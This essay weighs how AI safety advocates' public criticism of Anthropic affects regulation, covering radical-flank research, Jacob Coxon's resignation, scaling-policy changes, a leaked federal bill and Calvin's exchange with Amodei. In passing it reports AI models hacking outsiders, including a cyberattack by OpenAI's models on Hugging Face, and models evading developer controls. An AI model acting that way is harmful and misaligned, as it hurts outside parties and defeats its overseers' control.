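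This did not persuade Sacks, who made much the same accusation in October. It might have more effect on someone who is undecided. As an invented example, suppose a legislator thinks a safety group is equally likely to be Anthropic's front or independent, and that a front would publicly attack Anthropic over something important with probability 10%, and an independent group with probability 60%. If the group attacks, the odds that it is a front fall from 1:1 to 10:60, a probability of about 14%. If it says nothing, the odds rise to 90:40, or about 69%. On these numbers, advocates who keep quiet for the sake of unity make Sacks's theory look more likely.

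The result depends on how likely a front would be to make that kind of criticism. If the legislator thinks a front would stage an attack 40% of the time to look independent, the same attack only lowers the probability that the group is a front from 50% to 40%. Criticism that makes Anthropic lose staff or votes is therefore more convincing than general complaints. But the criticism that best proves independence is also the most likely to make a company regret supporting a law.

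The calculation also covers only the accusation that a group isn't independent of Anthropic. A group can be independent of Anthropic and still depend on effective altruist donors or be wrong about AI.

### The radical flank effect

Harsh critics might help more moderate advocates by making them look reasonable. Miles hoped for something like this when he told Shapira that he wanted more people "yelling and screaming", so that he could disagree with them whenever they exaggerated. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's radicals affect support for its moderates. It is positive if the moderates gain by contrast, and negative if the public blames them for what the radicals do.

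*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 participants and one on climate with 1,656. Each participant first read about one group. The researchers separately varied whether its aims and its tactics were moderate or radical. In the animal rights experiment, the radical aim was to end all human use of animal products. Moderate tactics were peaceful marches and teach-ins, while radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing meat trucks with blood and entrails. In the climate experiment, radical activists damaged property and threw stones at the cars of fossil fuel workers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

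Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group in both experiments. In the animal rights experiment, average support was 5.25 on a seven-point scale after participants read about radical tactics and 5.01 after they read about moderate ones. In the climate experiment, the averages were 73.15 and 69.31 on a 100-point scale. Both differences are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Radical tactics also reduced support for the group that used them, from 3.94 to 2.99 in the animal rights experiment. Radical aims made no clear difference to support for the moderates, and Simpson and colleagues found no sign that the effect of radical tactics depended on political party.

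These experiments give little reason to expect that Anthropic's critics make anyone else more popular, because most of the critics are radical in their aims, such as halting work on superintelligence, rather than in their tactics. The radicals in the experiments also attacked meat producers and oil companies, never the moderates. The experiments therefore did not test what happens when an advocate calls Anthropic reckless, since other advocates may count the company as an ally.

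The study's design probably also favoured a positive effect, because participants read about the two groups one after the other, which sharpens contrasts. Simpson and colleagues warned that opponents could weaken or reverse the effect by persuading the public that the two factions are the same. Krishnan tries to do this with the phrase "AI safety industrial complex".

Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) found a less stable effect in real news coverage. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, they used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments, to see how coverage of Last Generation, whose members blocked roads, affected attitudes to the milder Fridays for Future. When coverage of Last Generation rose over a 30-day period, news articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future than its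 own coverage would predict. So did comments at left-leaning outlets, but comments at right-leaning outlets became less favourable. The gains did not last over longer periods. American AI politics may resemble this case more than the experiments, since the people attacking safety advocates are mostly on the right and already dislike them.

### Coxon's resignation and the backlash

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts on X. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and thought neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they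 trusted no rival to be as careful. This is close to Shapira's complaint, but Coxon had been doing the work himself.

Public criticism of Anthropic did not stop people from worrying about AI. The posts had 173 million views by 25 September. Johnston's account of the aftermath cites Blue Rose Research polling which suggests that AI gained more importance for the public in one week than in the whole year before. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, and that Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

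It is harder to say how much of this Coxon caused. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", his post reached only about a million people. Leike's 2024 post reached 6.1 million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since most Americans had turned against new data centres by September. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, points to events that had already unsettled people, including a cyberattack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face.

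Coxon's colleagues also backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Amodei did not retreat from his warnings either, although awestover's argument might have suggested he would. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then published an essay on slowing AI development, "We Must Pace the Frontier", though paddo reads it as a plan to keep building.

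Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts from X, picked out dozens of accounts attacking safety advocates, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. All nine existed before Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, and all spiked immediately afterward. The accounts included those of the White House, a16z, "All-In" and the campaign fund Leading the Future, along with commentators with no known ties to the industry.

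The nine lines included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. None of these four repeats safety advocates' own complaints about Anthropic. Some of the accounts did accuse advocates of entrenching OpenAI and Anthropic, but accelerationists had been making this capture argument since 2023. A few commentators on the left dismissed safety fears as industry hype, which is also far from what Coxon said.

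Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that was among the nonprofits OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, and he plainly sympathises with the people under attack. His *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (January 2026) had already raised the suspicion that somebody was paying conservative influencers to oppose limits on chip sales to China.

Johnston's keyword search could miss an accelerationist who quoted Coxon or Shapira in words he did not search for. He chose accounts because they took part in the backlash, so the sample cannot show how much of all the criticism came from the industry. Nearly everyone was talking more about AI that month, so some rise in every category was likely. Counts of posts also do not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

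Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, illustrates how the attack on Coxon worked. Goertzel, an AI researcher, accepted that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt. He also repeated the press account that Coxon had left two months before his shares vested, a financial sacrifice that a front would avoid. But he described Coxon as a long-time doomer who had joined the industry and then chosen his moment with an effective altruist network's help. Coxon's resignation had made it very hard to call him Anthropic's agent, so the attack focused on his friends instead.

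Amodei's essay appeared so soon after the resignation that Johnston's counts cannot separate their effects. Johnston thinks the essay probably explains the attacks on METR. The attacks he describes target the case for regulation and the people making it, and hardly address what Coxon said about Anthropic. Accelerationists were probably reacting to the growing demand for regulation. If so, Coxon could have said nothing about the company and still provoked them.

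## The case for holding Anthropic to account in public

Safety advocates who criticise Anthropic in public have different aims. Holly Elmore of Pause AI US wants to stop the company altogether. Nathan Calvin of Encode wants it to explain decisions that do not seem to fit its leaders' warnings.

### No exemption for the "good" company

Elmore's *Anthropic delenda est* answers people who ask why she attacks Anthropic when other AI companies are worse. The title adapts the Roman senator Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed. She holds that nobody should build superintelligence without the public's consent and scientific agreement that it is safe, so she thinks Anthropic does the same harm as its competitors. She thinks it also does a harm of its own, safetywashing, or presenting AI development as safer than it is by advertising concern for safety. She says many people feel unable to oppose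 an industry that includes one apparently good company, which makes all the companies harder to regulate.

She also argues that if advocates went after only xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and those companies fell, Anthropic would be "the last one standing" and the advocates would have won the race for it. She therefore wants a pause that binds every frontier company.

This is a good argument against boycotts or lawsuits that single out Anthropic's rivals. It is weaker against advocates who work for legislation, because a law like SB 53 binds Anthropic whether or not they criticise the company. Elmore gives no evidence that Anthropic's reputation has made people less willing to regulate the industry. Her complaint that Anthropic lobbies against regulation fits its conduct over SB 1047 much better than its endorsement of SB 53.

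Her argument about motive is weaker. She writes that Amodei planned from the beginning to become the favourite of the US national security establishment and then "own the Earth" once Claude was superintelligent. She offers this as her own reading and cites no document or named witness. It resembles Gavin Baker's story that Amodei expected Anthropic to be the only private company left, and an accelerationist could quote it with almost no changes.

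### The charges from Anthropic's record

Other critics, in long posts on the forums that safety advocates use, base their case on what Anthropic has said and done. Some accuse it of breaking an assurance to early supporters. Several of those supporters, including the investor Dustin Moskovitz, came away from conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it advertised as better than its competitors' models. Employees have replied that holding back was a general aim for a while and never a commitment. Because the conversations were private, outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic broke a promise or there was a misunderstanding.

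The charge about severance agreements is better supported. Anthropic asked some departing employees to promise not to criticise the company or reveal the promise. It addressed the matter publicly only in July 2024, after Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disclosed it. The co-founder Sam McCandlish then said Anthropic would not enforce the agreements, and that some were "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, said his was very explicit on this point.

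Critics also object to Anthropic's lobbying. On California's SB 1047, it opposed both the enforcement of safety standards before any harm had occurred and a new state agency to oversee them. It declined to endorse the bill after legislators had, by the critics' count, fully or partly accepted eight of the nine changes it requested. In 2025 Clark warned that New York's RAISE Act could expose smaller companies to multi-million-dollar fines, although the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power. An Anthropic researcher denied that the company had tried to kill SB 1047, saying it had tried to turn a strong bill that could not pass into a weaker one that could, though Newsom vetoed the weaker version.

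The changes to the responsible scaling policy may matter most, because Anthropic had offered the policy as a reason to trust it while it built more capable models. The 2023 version committed the company to manage its finances so that it could pause training if necessary. A later version dropped this commitment, and critics say the published list of changes did not mention the removal. In October 2024 Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level of danger before training models at the level below. In May 2025, a week before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by employees who already had access to the systems that run the model. Version 3 went further. Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, says it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk.

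That last change is defensible, because a company that stops alone loses influence while less careful competitors carry on. But Anthropic knew this when it promised to stop, and the promise is worth very little if the company can drop it once stopping would hurt its business.

These critics mostly address Anthropic's employees. They want staff to demand answers from the board, and those who make the models more capable to consider stopping. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. The usual objection is that their departure would cause only a fairly short delay and leave frontier development to people who do not worry about the risk.

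The critics answer by pointing to the history of Anthropic's founders. Amodei and several of his co-founders led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and published research showing how reliably language models improve with more data and computing power. Defenders of that work said somebody else would have done it soon, that going first would leave time to make the models safe, and that gradual progress was safer than a sudden jump later. The critics reply that Google's executives were reluctant to invest heavily in such models until ChatGPT appeared. We can't know what would have happened otherwise, but the example suggests that researchers worried about AI can speed up a race by joining it.

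The Anthropic researcher who defended the company's lobbying also said he had non-public information that pointed in a very different direction from the charges. He had written down in advance what would make him resign, including a severe or wilful violation of the scaling policy. This is some evidence that he is sincere, but outsiders cannot check his information. Another commenter, from outside Anthropic, agreed that the company had done various shady things but thought "untrustworthy" was too vague a verdict. He wanted critics to name a standard, show that Anthropic had broken it, and say whether other AI companies did better. The critic he was answering replied that a blunt description of a whole organisation can be accurate, and asked him to point out factual errors.

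Much of this disagreement comes from different estimates of the danger. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely can credit Anthropic with safer products and useful research, while someone who thinks it likely will see those gains as small compared with the harm of a faster race. Mowshowitz similarly thinks a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. In "Anthropic Versus Anthropic", he says the company looks great if its methods can solve the problem, but things look grim for everyone if they cannot.

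In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) avoids the question by judging Anthropic on its own leaders' beliefs. They say they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than others. Soares is not sure whether that justifies building superintelligence, but he is sure that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances. He complains that when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill everyone, Amodei changed the subject to whether Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, was mainly criticising Anthropic. This is a small sign that criticism can make a company's leaders warn less plainly, as awestover feared, though Amodei was also calling for slower AI development at about that time.

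### The leaked federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its provisions. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically examine AI companies and their frontier models. The companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

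The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. According to the cybersecurity newsletter *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a federal judge would make the decision, and the draft would preempt some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed 13 months earlier.

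Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates attacked the draft at once and that some were "viscerally angry". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He thought the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was, and he feared that passing a weak law would forestall a stronger one. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and he worried most about how much state law it would override.

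Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics over the following days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply and disputes it point by point. Cimino said that Congress should override state law only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that some members would not pass any bill without preemption. He promised to reword the draft to make clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. The draft already let states keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability.

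Cimino pointed out that Anthropic had taken the thresholds from California law, though he accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. But the figures have a different role in the draft bill, which weakens his defence. In SB 53 they define the risks that companies must publish plans for, while in the draft bill they set what the government would have to prove in court before it could stop anything. Evidence that a model might one day kill 50 people is a good reason to demand a plan, but it may not show that the danger is imminent.

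Cimino compared the blocking power to how officials deal with urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants, and said that courts should guard against its abuse. Mowshowitz replied that the comparison works against the draft. Under American workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary court order against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer. He wants AI handled the same way, with the model taken down before the case is argued, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He also noted that an evaluator chosen by the company might be the government's only source of information about what was happening inside the company.

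Within four days of the leak, public criticism had won a promise to rewrite the part of the bill on preemption. Cimino offered only further discussion on blocking and thresholds.

Accelerationists would find this quarrel awkward to use. Advocates were complaining that the draft was too easy on AI companies and overrode too much state law, and Sacks had backed the moratorium on state laws. He could fairly point out that a large company was writing rules for its own industry and paying its own inspectors, but that would be regulatory capture through a weak law, and he had accused Anthropic of frightening people into strict ones.

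EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that on 7 December Amodei admitted mistakes, said he had not read the draft, and said his team had gone beyond its task. But in October a company spokesperson had said that the bill represented proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June. If Amodei is right, the draft is weak evidence of his own motives. It still reflects badly on how Anthropic supervises its lobbying on a subject he considers extremely important.

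### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Calvin, by then Encode's chief strategy officer, was not satisfied with Cimino's answer. On 19 October he wrote that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He listed nine things from the past year that made him wonder what kind of company Anthropic was.

Four of them were about speed. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, signed deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, reported that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks, and devoted a great deal of computing power to speeding up its own research. Two concerned its rules: version 3 of the scaling policy, and a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. The last three concerned what it told other people. It had written to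 Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were better explained by a misconfiguration than by misaligned goals, a claim it later walked back. It had also commented that "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House announced accords on superintelligence, and had circulated the draft bill.

Amodei replied at length on 21 October. He thanked Calvin and said something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not get "harshly criticized basically every day". According to Mowshowitz's summary, he agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better and took responsibility for them. He treated the four items about speed as ordinary business that predated his call for slower development, and defended the rule changes as necessary for flexibility.

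Amodei conceded the items that were easiest to concede, two statements and a draft. He conceded none of the others, which bear directly on how fast Anthropic builds and what could make it stop. He said that much of what Calvin disliked followed from Anthropic's strategy, a "race to the top" in which it shows that careful development is possible and so raises standards across the industry. He thinks this works much better if the company is at the frontier. Calvin's first four items are roughly what staying there requires, so Amodei could hardly apologise for them without giving up the strategy.

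Amodei also listed nine of his own decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready, and he thought the delay had probably used up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic also applied unusually strict filters to questions about biology, refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, and supported SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular. He said it had argued for a stronger version of the bill than the one that passed.

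Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly and does not think any of them was a scheme, though he suspects that Anthropic had to make several of them for other legitimate reasons. The list is good evidence against the idea that Anthropic cares only about money. It is a weaker answer to Calvin, because a company can delay one model by four months and still be racing. Mowshowitz still called the reply "amazingly great" and wanted more exchanges like it from everyone.

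### Which criticisms are hardest to misuse

Criticising Anthropic's conduct is safer than guessing at its motives. Sacks's accusation was about motive, so an advocate who says that Amodei secretly wants to rule the world supports it, but saying that the draft bill set too high a bar for blocking a model gives Sacks almost no help. Claims about conduct are also easier to check, and the objections to the bill hold even if Amodei never read it. Still, some facts about conduct raise questions about motive. Anyone who learns that Anthropic removed a commitment without listing the change will wonder why, and an opponent can offer an explanation.

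Specific criticism best preserves a company's reasons for supporting regulation. Anthropic could respond to the complaint about preemption by changing the wording, and its critics could then say that it had improved. It has no comparable way to respond to being called untrustworthy or evil. Specific objections also help legislators, who need to know which clause to change more than what critics think of the company.

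But critics who stick to single items may win small concessions and miss the larger problem. This seems to be what Calvin meant by the heart of the issue. His list is a sensible compromise, because each item is specific enough to answer and the general charge rests on all nine together. Amodei's reply shows that this approach has limits too, since he could apologise for three items without answering the general charge.

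Advocates can also reject a false accusation while making a true one, as Mowshowitz did when Sacks attacked Anthropic. This gives the company some public support while it is under attack and makes the critic look independent of both sides. It offers less protection against selective quotation, as Semafor's treatment of Shapira showed. The rejection probably has to be in the same sentence as the criticism to have much chance of being quoted.

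None of these habits would stop Anthropic from losing staff, because a researcher who leaves over a fair, specific and well-documented complaint is as much of a loss as one who leaves over a slogan. That loss is part of what Bengio and Elmore want. They disagree about strategy with people like Miles, who wants some worried researchers inside the companies, and more careful language would not resolve that disagreement.
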